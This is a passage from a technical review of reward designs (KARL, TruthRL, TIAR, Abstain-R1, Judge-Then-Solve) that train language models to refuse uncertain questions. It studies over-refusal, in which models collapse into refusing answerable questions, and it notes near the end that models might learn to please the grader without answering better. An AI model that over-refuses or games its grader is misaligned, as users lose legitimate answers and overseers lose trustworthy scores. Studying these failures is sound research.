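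The weight α has to be greater than 1. Without the correctness term, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence scores 0.79 on average, while one that always answers wrongly and reports 0% scores a perfect 1. Training could therefore make the model worse at hard questions, since consistent failure is easy to predict. With α at 2, the first model scores 1.39 and the second still scores 1.

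On the same mix of questions that had caused the collapse, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's reported confidence passed the threshold on 47% of the easy questions before training and about 80% after. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, reported confidence passed the threshold on 98% of the easy questions, and accuracy reached 94%.

The confidence reports came from a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state, so whether a model can learn to state its confidence in words this way remains untested. All the models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and in the experiments that collapsed, the model chose between two tokens to answer or refuse instead of writing an ordinary reply. Che and colleagues also don't report how many hard questions the repaired models would answer wrongly at the threshold, so readers can't weigh the recovered answers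 against the errors that come with them.

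## What happens when only refusals of answerable questions are penalized?

The flat refusal reward gives a refusal the same score whether the model would have answered correctly or not. To penalize only refusals of questions the model can answer, a trainer has to know which training questions those are. Some methods infer this from the replies the model generates during training, and others use labels made beforehand. A few train on problems that nobody could solve, so the label depends on the problem and not on the model.

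### A penalty that depends on the group

Gao and colleagues designed KARL after the flat reward had pushed their Llama model towards refusing everything. For each training question, the model generates eight replies and a larger language model grades them. If at least one reply is correct, the question counts as solvable, so correct replies score +1 and both refusals and wrong answers score −1. If no reply is correct, refusals score +1 and wrong answers score −1.

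This test is lenient, so it favors answering even when the model is usually wrong. A simplified calculation, which comes from none of the papers, shows by how much. Suppose the model has a chance p of getting a question right, the group has G replies, and all the others attempt an answer. Answering earns 2p − 1 on average. Refusing earns +1 if the other G − 1 replies all fail, which has probability (1 − p)^(G−1), and −1 otherwise. Answering therefore pays when

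p > (1 − p)^(G−1).

With eight replies, the threshold is about 20%, compared with 50% under the flat three-way reward. At 20%, the model gives four wrong answers for every correct one.

The threshold rises as more of the other replies become refusals, because with fewer attempts, it is less likely that any is correct. If only m of the other replies attempt an answer, the condition becomes p > (1 − p)^m.

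| Other replies that attempt an answer | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| 7 | 20% |
| 4 | 28% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0 | never |

The last row overstates the problem, because training depends on each reply's advantage within its group, not its raw reward. When seven replies refuse and one answers, the answer again gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, so training favors answering when the chance of being right is above 50%, as it does with the flat reward. The conditional penalty thus lowers this threshold only while the model attempts most questions.

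The conditional reward also doesn't help with the groups that cause the abstention trap, which contain only wrong answers and refusals. A refusal in these groups has the same advantage whether it scores +1 or 0, so the two rewards differ only in groups that also contain a correct answer.

### Exploring before refusing

To get past the trap, Gao and colleagues split the training into two stages. In the exploratory stage, which is the first half of the training steps, half of the questions use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A group containing only wrong answers and refusals then earns all zeros, so it no longer pushes the model towards refusing. The other half of the questions use the conditional reward, which keeps some refusals among the model's replies.

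In the calibration stage, the conditional reward applies to every question. By then the model answers more questions correctly, and the aim is to turn its remaining errors into refusals.

The researchers trained on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions. Early in training, correct answers rose about as fast as under the right-or-wrong reward at all three batch sizes, including the smallest, where training with the flat reward had collapsed. Each cell of the table gives a finished model's correct, wrong and refused rates in percent.

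| Model and test | Right-or-wrong reward | Flat three-way reward | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 76.8 / 23.2 / 0.0 | 61.4 / 6.3 / 32.3 | 67.9 / 8.6 / 23.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BioASQ | 66.0 / 34.0 / 0.0 | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 82.4 / 17.6 / 0.0 | 71.9 / 10.0 / 18.1 | 80.0 / 10.9 / 9.1 |
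| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 64.2 / 35.8 / 0.0 | 39.2 / 8.6 / 52.2 | 51.7 / 17.4 / 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BioASQ | 60.7 / 39.3 / 0.0 | 25.2 / 7.0 / 67.8 | 43.0 / 21.8 / 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 87.6 / 12.4 / 0.0 | 83.6 / 8.2 / 8.2 | 87.2 / 10.5 / 2.3 |

Models trained with KARL gave more correct answers than those trained with the flat reward in all eight rows, but also more wrong ones. For Llama, correct answers always increased more than wrong ones, rising 7.8 points against 5.2 on Natural Questions and 18.7 against 5.5 on BioASQ. Qwen's results were less impressive. On Natural Questions, its correct answers rose 14.4 points and its wrong ones 19.1.

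One ARC question shows the kind of refusal that KARL removes. In it, farmers hunt the local hawks until none are left, and the model must choose what is likely to happen next. The model trained with the flat reward reasoned that the chickens would multiply, then added that it didn't know the exact outcome, which counts as a refusal. The KARL model chose the correct option, that mice and rats would increase.

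Gao and colleagues say KARL cuts wrong answers while maintaining accuracy. This is true relative to the untuned models, whose correct rates were within four points of KARL's on every test. But compared with the right-or-wrong reward, KARL lowered Llama's correct rate on Natural Questions by 13.6 points and its wrong rate by 27.0. For Qwen on BioASQ, the correct rate fell by 17.7 points and the wrong rate by 17.5.

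Training with KARL did little harm to Llama's reasoning. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the model's correct rate fell from 64.3% to 62.5% with KARL and to 53.4% with the flat reward. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it rose from 83.7% to 86.1% with KARL.

### Which part of KARL does the work?

Gao and colleagues also trained Llama with parts of the method missing. The cells again show correct, wrong and refused rates.

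| Training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat three-way reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 61.4 / 6.3 / 32.3 | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0 | 71.9 / 10.0 / 18.1 |
| Conditional reward alone | 36.0 / 14.0 / 50.0 | 62.7 / 7.6 / 29.7 | 52.7 / 8.3 / 39.0 | 79.4 / 14.2 / 6.4 |
| Both stages (KARL) | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 67.9 / 8.6 / 23.5 | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8 | 80.0 / 10.9 / 9.1 |
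| Exploratory stage only | 50.6 / 31.4 / 18.0 | 74.9 / 14.5 / 10.6 | 65.6 / 20.6 / 13.8 | 81.5 / 17.8 / 0.8 |

On Natural Questions, which the model trained on, the conditional reward alone barely improved on the flat one, raising correct answers by 1.1 points and wrong answers by 2.5. The exploratory stage raised correct answers by another 6.7 points and wrong answers by another 2.7. It also supplied most of the recovered answers on TriviaQA, but on BioASQ and ARC-Challenge most of them came from the conditional reward alone.

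Gao and colleagues didn't try the flat reward after the exploratory stage, so we can't tell whether the calibration stage needs a conditional penalty.

Extending the exploratory stage from none of training to half of it raised correct answers on Natural Questions from 36.0% to 42.7% and wrong answers from 14.0% to 16.7%. Extending it to all of training added 7.9 points of correct answers but 14.7 points of wrong ones.

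When every question in the exploratory stage used the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped refusing altogether. The calibration stage couldn't bring refusals back because there were none left to reward. The finished model got 55.5% of Natural Questions right and the rest wrong.

The calculation above predicts that larger groups will make the model answer more often, since more replies give each question more chances to pass the test. Llama's results on Natural Questions only partly fit this prediction.

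| Replies per group | Threshold if the others all attempt | Correct / wrong / refused |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | 32.2 / 12.0 / 56.8 |
| 8 | 20% | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 |
| 16 | 13% | 41.8 / 16.0 / 42.2 |

(The figures for four replies add up to 101%.) Increasing the number of replies from four to eight had the expected effect, but increasing it to sixteen changed almost nothing. Gao and colleagues attribute the poor result with four replies to noise, because a small sample often contains no correct reply even when the model can produce one.

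The choice of training questions mattered as much as the reward. When the researchers trained only on questions that Llama already got right about 90% of the time, the finished model refused 0.5% of Natural Questions and got 51.0% wrong. This happened because, at 90% accuracy, all eight attempts in a group are wrong only about once in a hundred million groups. Nearly every refusal then scores −1, so the conditional reward acts like a right-or-wrong reward. Training on questions that Llama got right about 10% of the time gave 43.0% correct and 18.4% wrong, close to the standard result.

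### When the labels are fixed in advance

KARL tests each question with the model's current replies. *TruthRL* includes an experiment with rewards based on labels fixed before training.

A question is labeled unknown only if all 256 sampled replies failed, the same test used for the paper's R-Tuning baseline. For an unknown question, a refusal scored +1 and any other reply −1. For a known question, a correct answer scored +1 and a wrong one −1, while a refusal scored 0 in the three-way version and −1 in the right-or-wrong version. The table gives the correct, wrong and refused rates, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B with documents.

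| Reward | CRAG | Average of four test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 60.3 / 39.5 / 0.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 |
| Right-or-wrong with labels | 58.0 / 30.6 / 11.4 | 50.0 / 38.3 / 11.7 |
| Three-way | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Three-way with labels | 54.6 / 21.9 / 23.5 | 42.1 / 18.9 / 39.0 |

Adding labels to the three-way reward made results slightly worse. On CRAG, the model's correct rate fell by 2.0 points and its wrong rate rose by 2.5. Its truthfulness score, which is the correct rate minus the wrong rate, fell from 37.2 to 32.7. The researchers attribute this to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training.

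The reward suggests a more specific version of this explanation. At first, almost every group for an unknown question contains only wrong answers and refusals. In such groups, as with KARL, the higher score for refusing changes nothing. The labels therefore make little difference until the model learns to answer an unknown question, and then they give the correct answer a score of −1. Their main effect is to penalize newly learned answers, because they leave the reward for known questions unchanged and so never penalize a wrongful refusal.

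The right-or-wrong version penalizes refusals of known questions, so it is closer to KARL. On CRAG, it raised correct answers by 1.4 points and wrong answers by 11.2 points compared with the plain three-way reward. By a calculation like the one for KARL, when the label is based on 256 samples, answering is the better choice whenever the model's chance of being right is above about 2%.

KARL's experiments suggest that keeping the test of answerability up to date is not enough by itself. On Natural Questions, the conditional reward alone did little better than the flat reward, even though it used the model's current replies. But the two studies trained on different questions, and neither compared fixed and current labels with everything else held equal.

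### A penalty that grows with the success rate

KARL's test has only two outcomes, so a question that the model gets right once in eight attempts counts the same as one it gets right every time. Pan and colleagues started from the flat three-way reward of *TruthRL* and developed TIAR (trajectory-informed advantage reweighting), in which the reward for refusing follows a sliding scale. They estimate the model's chance of being right from the replies that attempt an answer:

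p = correct replies ÷ (correct replies + wrong replies).

They reason that a refusal avoids an expected loss of 1 − p and gives up an expected gain of p, where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed, so its reward should be the difference, 1 − 2p. A refusal then scores +1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed, and −1 if all succeed.

This leaves the answering threshold at 50%, the same as under the flat reward, because 2p − 1 is greater than 1 − 2p only when p is above one half. But on average, answering earns 4p − 2 more than refusing, which is twice the gap under the flat reward. At p = 80%, the gap is 1.2 instead of 0.6, and at p = 20%, it is −1.2 instead of −0.6. TIAR therefore gives the model a stronger incentive to answer above the threshold and to refuse below it.

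Using 1 − 2p directly as the reward for refusals would make the model learn less from its rare correct answers to hard questions. In a group with one correct answer, three wrong ones and four refusals, p is 25%, so each refusal earns 0.5 instead of 0. This raises the group's average reward and lowers the correct answer's advantage from +1.89 to +1.26. When Pan and colleagues tried this version, average accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the flat reward.

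TIAR avoids the side effect by computing the ordinary advantages from the flat three-way reward and then adding 1 − 2p to the advantage of each refusal. The advantages of correct and wrong answers don't change. The table below shows a refusal's advantage in groups of eight with four refusals, calculated from each method's formulas.

| Correct and wrong replies in the group | Flat reward | KARL's conditional reward | TIAR |
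|---|---|---|---|
| 0 correct, 4 wrong | +1.00 | +1.00 | +2.00 |
| 1 correct, 3 wrong | +0.38 | −0.38 | +0.88 |
| 2 correct, 2 wrong | 0.00 | −0.58 | 0.00 |
| 3 correct, 1 wrong | −0.38 | −0.77 | −0.88 |
| 4 correct, 0 wrong | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

KARL and TIAR differ most on questions that the model occasionally gets right. KARL discourages refusing them, while TIAR encourages refusal more strongly than the flat reward does. TIAR also doubles the push towards refusing in the first row, where the abstention trap begins.

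Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 656 CRAG questions for 20 updates. They tested the models on AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets covering six reasons for refusing. Their main measure is an F1 score that combines the share of unanswerable questions the model refused with the share of its refusals that were justified. They measured accuracy on the questions that have reference answers. The table shows one dataset for each reason for refusing, with F1 first and accuracy second.

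| Reason for refusing | Llama, flat reward | Llama, TIAR | Qwen, flat reward | Qwen, TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 95.8 / 87.0 | 97.9 / 87.0 | 85.2 / 100.0 | 79.3 / 100.0 |
| Unclear intent | 84.5 / 71.7 | 84.6 / 70.7 | 90.8 / 98.1 | 91.2 / 98.3 |
| Outdated information | 74.7 / 54.0 | 74.5 / 55.0 | 81.1 / 90.0 | 80.4 / 88.0 |
| Missing context | 78.9 / 90.3 | 77.6 / 91.7 | 92.9 / 98.3 | 94.0 / 98.5 |
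| False premise | 58.0 / 50.5 | 58.2 / 48.4 | 79.1 / 84.6 | 79.7 / 81.8 |
| Subjective question | 74.8 / 70.7 | 76.2 / 70.7 | 86.7 / 96.7 | 87.2 / 95.7 |

TIAR had the higher F1 score in eight of the twelve comparisons, but never by more than 2.1 points, and in one comparison it scored 5.9 points lower. Its accuracy was higher in four comparisons, lower in five and the same in three. Over the whole benchmark, TIAR had a higher F1 score than the flat reward on 17 of 31 test sets and higher accuracy on 11 of 24, which is about what chance would produce.

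According to the abstract, TIAR has the best F1 scores in five of the six categories. In the results for individual datasets, TIAR is best or tied for best in two categories for Llama and three for Qwen, compared with the four other training methods.

Each result comes from a single training run, and the noise seems larger than the effect. Pan and colleagues report the flat-reward model's average accuracy as 67.07% in one comparison and 72.7% in another. When they added only 0.3 times the adjustment, accuracy on the outdated-information questions fell from 54.0% to 37.0%, although adding half or all of it raised accuracy slightly. The two rewards should also give similar results because both set the threshold at 50%. TIAR might reach that threshold faster or more reliably, but establishing this would take repeated runs.

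### When refusing scores worse than guessing

If a problem lacks a fact needed to solve it, the trainer can label it unanswerable without testing the model. Liang and colleagues used such labels to train Abstain-R1, their 3-billion-parameter model. On answerable problems, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal −1. On unanswerable problems, any answer scores 0. A refusal scores 1 if it correctly explains what is missing, and 0.3 if it doesn't.

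A model that knew a problem was answerable would never refuse under these rewards, since even a hopeless guess scores a point more. Refusals survive only because the model can't always tell the two kinds of problem apart. Let s be the chance that the problem is answerable, as far as the model can tell, p the chance of solving it if it is, and k the penalty for refusing an answerable problem. Suppose that a refusal of an unanswerable problem earns the full point. Answering earns sp on average, and refusing earns (1 − s) − ks. Answering pays when

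s > 1 ÷ (1 + k + p).

Liang and colleagues tested penalties of 0, 0.5 and 1. The second column of the table applies the formula to a problem the model would solve half the time.

| Penalty | Answering pays if s is above | Correct (answerable) | Wrong (answerable) | Refused (answerable) | Refused (unanswerable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 48.8% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| 0 | 67% | 46.1% | 17.7% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
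| 0.5 | 50% | 57.1% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 40% | 57.2% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Without a penalty, the model refused more than a third of the answerable problems and solved fewer of them than before training. A penalty of 0.5 raised correct answers by 11.0 points and wrong answers by only 2.4 points. But it also raised the share of unanswerable problems for which the model fabricated an answer instead of refusing, from 17.6% to 36.1%.

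Doubling the penalty to 1 had almost no further benefit on answerable problems. Refusals fell by 2.4 points, but correct answers rose by only 0.1, so nearly all of the extra attempts were wrong. Refusals of unanswerable problems rose by 4.2 points, although a larger penalty should make them rarer. The increase could be a chance difference between training runs.

Even with the full penalty, the model refused slightly more answerable problems after training (20.4%) than before (18.8%). Its accuracy gain also depended on the test. On Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice benchmark it hadn't trained on, its correct rate rose by only 0.4 percentage points. Its refusal rate there rose by 1.5 points on answerable questions and from 30.0% to 40.1% on unanswerable ones.

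### Judging the question before solving it

Abstain-R1 can work through a problem before it decides whether to refuse. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the model decide first in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, often notice during their reasoning that a question lacks a needed fact, but then assume a value for it and answer anyway. In the paper's tests, Qwen3-30B noticed missing information in 52.9% of such questions and refused only 21.1%.

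The Judge-Then-Solve method requires the model to first list what the question provides, check whether anything is missing, and declare the question answerable or unanswerable. If it declares the question unanswerable, it must stop reasoning and refuse. In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, eats two slices herself, and the question is how many slices are left. The model should stop as soon as it finds that the total number of slices is missing.

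Gu and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on 1,091 examples in this format and then used reinforcement learning. The main scores are the same as in Abstain-R1: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for refusing a question that has an answer. Refusing a question with missing information scores 1. The model gets extra points for following the format and for acting on its own judgment, and the score is adjusted slightly for length.

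They compared this with reinforcement learning that used the same main scores but no judgment step, and with prompting the model to check for missing information. The rates in the table are averages over a set of questions with missing premises and four parts of AbstentionBench.

| Model and training | Correct (enough information) | Refused (enough information) | Refused (missing information) |
|---|---|---|---|
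| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, untrained | 91.8% | 0.0% | 18.6% |
| Prompt only | 89.1% | 0.4% | 52.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, no judgment step | 90.3% | 0.6% | 52.7% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 86.8% | 7.6% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 97.5% | 0.0% | 21.1% |
| Prompt only | 94.0% | 1.2% | 65.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, no judgment step | 96.1% | 1.0% | 63.6% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 93.4% | 5.3% | 72.4% |

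The judgment step led both models to refuse more than 99% of the questions where they detected missing information. But it also made them refuse far more answerable questions, although the penalty for doing so was the same as in the runs without the step. One likely reason is that the model now decides whether a problem is answerable before trying to solve it, and some problems look incomplete until the model works through them. The supervised examples and the extra rewards could also have contributed, since the runs differed in those too.

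Gu and colleagues consider the lost answers a minor drawback because, in fields such as medicine, an unsupported answer can do more harm than an unnecessary refusal. The size of this drawback in practice depends on how often questions lack information. If 100 of every 1,000 questions did, Qwen3 would give about 9 fewer fabricated answers and about 24 fewer correct ones with Judge-Then-Solve than with reinforcement learning without the judgment step. The DeepSeek model would give about 36 fewer fabricated answers and about 32 fewer correct ones.

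## How many wrong answers does each recovered answer cost?

Most of the methods so far recover correct answers but also add some wrong ones. Dividing the increase in wrong answers by the increase in correct ones gives a ratio that can be used to compare very different methods. A ratio of 0.5 means one extra wrong answer for every two extra correct ones, which is worthwhile as long as one wrong answer does less harm than two correct answers do good.

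### The exchange rates

The table lists changes in percentage points, from the cheapest recovery to the most expensive.

| What changed | Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Wrong per correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues: penalty for refusing answerable problems raised from 0 to 0.5 | Qwen2.5-3B, answerable problems | +11.0 | +2.4 | 0.2 |
| Gao and colleagues: KARL instead of the flat reward | Llama-3.1-8B, BioASQ | +18.7 | +5.5 | 0.3 |
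| Cheng and colleagues: DPO instead of supervised tuning | Llama-2-7b-chat, TriviaQA | +10.7 | about +5 | 0.5 |
| *TruthRL*: refusal reward lowered from +0.5 to 0 | Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | +6.1 | +3.6 | 0.6 |
| Sun and colleagues: DPO loss added | Llama-2-7B, three question sets with documents | +16.4 | +10.0 | 0.6 |
| Gao and colleagues: KARL instead of the flat reward | Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | +7.8 | +5.2 | 0.7 |
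| Liang and colleagues: unanswerable problems left out of training | Qwen2.5-3B, answerable problems | +10.3 | +9.6 | 0.9 |
| Gao and colleagues: KARL instead of the flat reward | Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | +14.4 | +19.1 | 1.3 |
| *GRait*: least reliable known questions kept instead of most reliable | Llama-3-8B, MMLU | +13.6 | +18.4 | 1.4 |
| *TruthRL*: RFT instead of R-Tuning | Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG without documents | +15.4 | +24.8 | 1.6 |
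| Zhu and colleagues: certainty filter instead of basic tuning | Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | +5.1 | +16.0 | 3.1 |
| Kalai and colleagues: answering without the two-answer check | GPT-5, SimpleQA | +7 | +30 | 4.3 |
| Gao and colleagues: RLKF instead of refusal-aware tuning | Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | +3.9 | +22.2 | 5.7 |
| Gao and colleagues: KARL trained on easy questions instead of a random sample | Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | +5.8 | +34.3 | 5.9 |
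| *TruthRL*: refusal reward lowered from 0 to −0.5 | Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | +1.1 | +7.5 | 6.8 |

The number of wrong answers added per recovered answer can vary widely for the same method. KARL, which penalizes refusals only when some sampled reply is correct, adds 0.3 on one test and 1.3 on another. The number also rises as a model answers more. In *TruthRL*, the first half-point cut in the refusal reward added 0.6 wrong answers per correct one, and the next added 6.8. The model first resumes answering the questions it knows best, so each further step recovers harder questions.

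Liang and colleagues' figure of 0.2 extra wrong answers per recovered answer covers only problems that have an answer. The same penalty raised the share of unanswerable problems with a fabricated answer by 18.5 points. On a test split evenly between answerable and unanswerable problems, correct answers would rise by 5.5 points and wrong ones by about 10.5, which is 1.9 extra wrong answers per recovered answer.

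The number of wrong answers added per recovered answer is also unstable when the gain in correct answers is small. If the −0.5 run in *TruthRL* had gained 3 points of correct answers instead of 1.1, this ratio would be 2.5. Anyone who quotes the ratio should also give the changes in correct and wrong answers.

### Better choices or just more answers?

A method that adds both correct and wrong answers may have made the model better at choosing which questions to answer, or may only have made it answer more often. A simple calculation, which comes from none of the papers, helps to tell these apart.

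A developer who has a cautious model and one that answers everything can send a random share of the questions to the second. As that share grows, the correct rate and the wrong rate both move in a straight line from the cautious model's values to the other model's. Random mixing takes no skill at choosing questions, so a useful method should give more correct answers than the mix does at the same wrong rate.

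On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B got 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong with the flat reward, and 56.3% right and 43.7% wrong with the right-or-wrong reward. A developer who sent a random 16% of the questions to the second model and the rest to the first would match KARL's 16.7% wrong and get 38.4% right, compared with KARL's 42.7%.

| Method | Model and test | Wrong | Correct with a random mix | Correct with the method |
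|---|---|---|---|---|
| KARL | Llama-3.1-8B, BioASQ | 9.5% | 44.0% | 57.7% |
| KARL | Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 16.7% | 38.4% | 42.7% |
| KARL | Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 24.2% | 20.2% | 26.3% |
| Refusal reward of −0.5 | Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | 26.9% | 58.0% | 57.7% |
| RLKF | Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 40.6% | 32.9% | 28.7% |

These mixes use the flat-reward model as the cautious model, except for RLKF's mix, which uses the refusal-aware model. RLKF's mix also uses a model tuned on unmodified answers as the model that answers everything.

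KARL beats the random mix in all three rows, even on Natural Questions with Qwen, where it added more wrong answers than correct ones. Penalizing every refusal by half a point did no better than the mix, and RLKF did worse. But a flat-reward model with a somewhat lower threshold would probably beat the mix too, because it would answer the questions it was surest of first. Gao and colleagues ran the flat reward at only one setting, so we can't tell from their results whether KARL would beat that model.

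The clearest improvements raise correct answers and lower wrong ones together, so they are worthwhile however heavily wrong answers are weighed. On Natural Questions, KARL gave Llama 17.9 points more correct answers and 1.7 points fewer wrong ones than refusal-aware tuning did. *TruthRL* reports another example, using repeated DPO. The researchers rebuilt the preference pairs from the latest model before each round. For questions the model could answer, the pairs ranked a correct answer above a wrong one and included no refusals. For other questions, they ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer.

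| Training (Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG with documents) | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO once | 50.5% | 43.7% | 5.8% |
| Three further rounds | 57.5% | 29.5% | 13.0% |
| Four further rounds | 52.9% | 33.9% | 13.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Three further rounds raised the rate of correct answers and lowered the rate of wrong ones. The fourth made both rates worse. The correct rate fell 4.6 points while refusals stayed almost level, so wrong answers replaced most of the lost correct ones, and a change in how often the model refused doesn't explain the drop. The three-way reward gave about one point fewer correct answers than the best round of DPO, but 10.1 points fewer wrong ones.

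### What the summary scores charge for an error

Many papers combine the three rates into one score and rank methods by it. Each score has its own penalty for an error, which papers often leave unstated. Below, the penalty is the number of correct answers that one error cancels when a refusal counts as zero.

The simplest measure is the truthfulness score in *TruthRL*, the correct rate minus the wrong rate, so one error cancels one correct answer. *TruthRL* also allows a weight for refusals, which works like the refusal reward in training. If each refusal adds half a point, one error cancels three correct answers, and if each refusal subtracts half a point, it takes three errors to cancel one correct answer.

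Zhu and colleagues use the Truthful Helpfulness Score to evaluate CRaFT, their method for selecting "I don't know" examples. They plot the correct rate against the wrong rate and draw lines from the origin to the starting model and the tuned model. The score compares the area of the triangle between those lines with the largest area possible. If the starting model had correct rate c₀ and wrong rate w₀, and the tuned model has c and w, this works out to

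c − w × (c₀ ÷ w₀).

An error therefore cancels out c₀ ÷ w₀ correct answers. The matching threshold is c₀ ÷ (c₀ + w₀), which is the starting model's accuracy on the questions it answered. Refusing at random scores zero, as it should, because it shrinks c and w in proportion. But the penalty for an error depends on the model and the test. It is 0.4 correct answers for Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions and 4.1 for Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge.

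These penalties for wrong answers decide some of the results. On ARC-Challenge with Llama-3, where the Truthful Helpfulness Score penalizes errors heavily, CRaFT beats basic tuning on that score by 21.4 to 12.2 but loses on correct minus wrong answers by 61.4 to 63.2. With Llama-2 on Natural Questions, where the penalty is light, the certainty filter scores 5.2 against 4.7 for basic tuning, although it added more than twice as many wrong answers as correct ones.

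Gao and colleagues rank methods by Rely, a score from *Rejection Improves Reliability*. With T for the correct rate, F for the wrong rate and U for the refused rate, all as fractions, it is

Rely = (1 − U)(1 − F) + UT.

Since the three rates add up to 1, this simplifies to 2T + F − (T + F)². Turning a few refusals into correct answers raises the score at a rate of 2U, and turning them into wrong answers changes it at a rate of 2U − 1. It therefore takes (1 − 2U) ÷ (2U) new correct answers to offset each new wrong answer.

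| Refused rate | Correct answers that one more error cancels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4 |
| 25% | 1 |
| 40% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0 |
| Above 50% | Less than none, because an extra error raises the score |

A model's Rely score can rise when it gives wrong answers instead of refusing. A model that refuses every question scores 0, while one that answers a fifth of the questions and gets them all wrong scores 0.16. This also affects published results, because several tuned models refuse more than half the questions. With the flat reward, Qwen2.5-7B refused 83.0% of Natural Questions and scored 26.0 (on a scale of 0 to 100). If it had answered another 10% of the questions wrongly instead of refusing them, it would have scored 31.6.

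Zhu and colleagues criticized Rely because it can give a higher score to a model that gets more questions wrong and no more right. In their example, two models each get 30% of questions right. The one that gets 20% wrong scores 0.55, while the one that gets 15% wrong scores 0.548. Their simplified formula for Rely mistakenly uses accuracy over answered questions instead of the share of all questions answered correctly.

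### When the ranking flips

Choosing between methods requires deciding how heavily to penalize errors. The table shows scores for four policies for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. Each score is the correct rate minus the penalty for errors, in points per 100 questions. The first policy, the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, never refuses.

| An error costs | Always answer | KARL | Flat reward | Always refuse |
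|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 correct answers | **45.4** | 38.5 | 32.0 | 0 |
| 1 correct answer | 12.6 | **26.0** | 23.4 | 0 |
| 2 correct answers | −31.1 | 9.3 | **11.9** | 0 |
| 4 correct answers | −118.5 | −24.1 | −11.1 | **0** |

Always answering scores best when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a correct one. KARL is best from there up to a penalty of 1.5 times the credit, and the flat reward is best from 1.5 to 3.0 times. Above 3.0 times, a program that always says "I don't know" beats all three models.

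With Qwen2.5-7B on the same test, the flat reward scores higher than KARL once the penalty for an error exceeds 0.75 of the credit for a correct answer, so it beats KARL when errors and correct answers count equally. Rely instead ranks KARL higher, with 51.3 against 26.0 for the flat reward.

KARL beats the flat reward in seven of Gao and colleagues' eight comparisons when an error cancels one correct answer, but in only two when an error cancels three. They write that KARL has the highest Rely score on every dataset and model, but in their results for Qwen on ARC-Challenge, the flat reward scores 91.1 and KARL 89.4.

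A developer who knows how many correct answers a wrong answer should cancel out can also adjust KARL's settings. Using the right-or-wrong reward on three quarters of the questions in KARL's exploratory stage, instead of half, gave 39.3% correct and 13.7% wrong answers for Llama on Natural Questions. This version does better than both standard KARL and the flat reward when each wrong answer cancels out between about 1.1 and 2 correct ones.

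### How reliable are these figures?

Most estimates of how many wrong answers come with each recovered answer are from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answering short factual questions. Gao and colleagues note that their reward, which scores replies only as correct, wrong or refused, is poorly suited to long answers that can be partly right. Few of the studies repeated their training runs, so we have to judge indirectly how much the results vary by chance.

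One clue is how smoothly the results change with a setting. Gao and colleagues varied the length of KARL's exploratory stage, which should gradually shift the model between cautious and bold answering.

| Exploratory stage, share of training | Correct | Wrong | Wrong per extra correct answer since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 14.0% | – |
| 25% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 42.7% | 16.7% | wrong answers fell |
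| 75% | 43.9% | 24.0% | 6.1 |
| 100% | 50.6% | 31.4% | 1.1 |

The number of extra wrong answers per recovered answer goes up and down instead of rising steadily, which suggests that differences of two or three points between single runs can arise by chance. The size of the test set explains only part of this, since a correct rate near 40% on the 3,610 questions in Zhu and colleagues' Natural Questions test has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

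The grader is probably a smaller problem when comparing runs within a study. *TruthRL* regraded its CRAG results with three language models. The untrained Llama's correct rate ranged from 47.2% to 49.4% depending on the grader, but with every grader, training raised the correct rate by 7.8 to 8.6 points and lowered the wrong-answer rate by 24.1 to 25.1 points. Gao and colleagues used the same model, Llama-3.3-70B, to reward replies in training and to grade the final tests, so their models could have learned to score well with that grader without answering better, and the tests would not show it.

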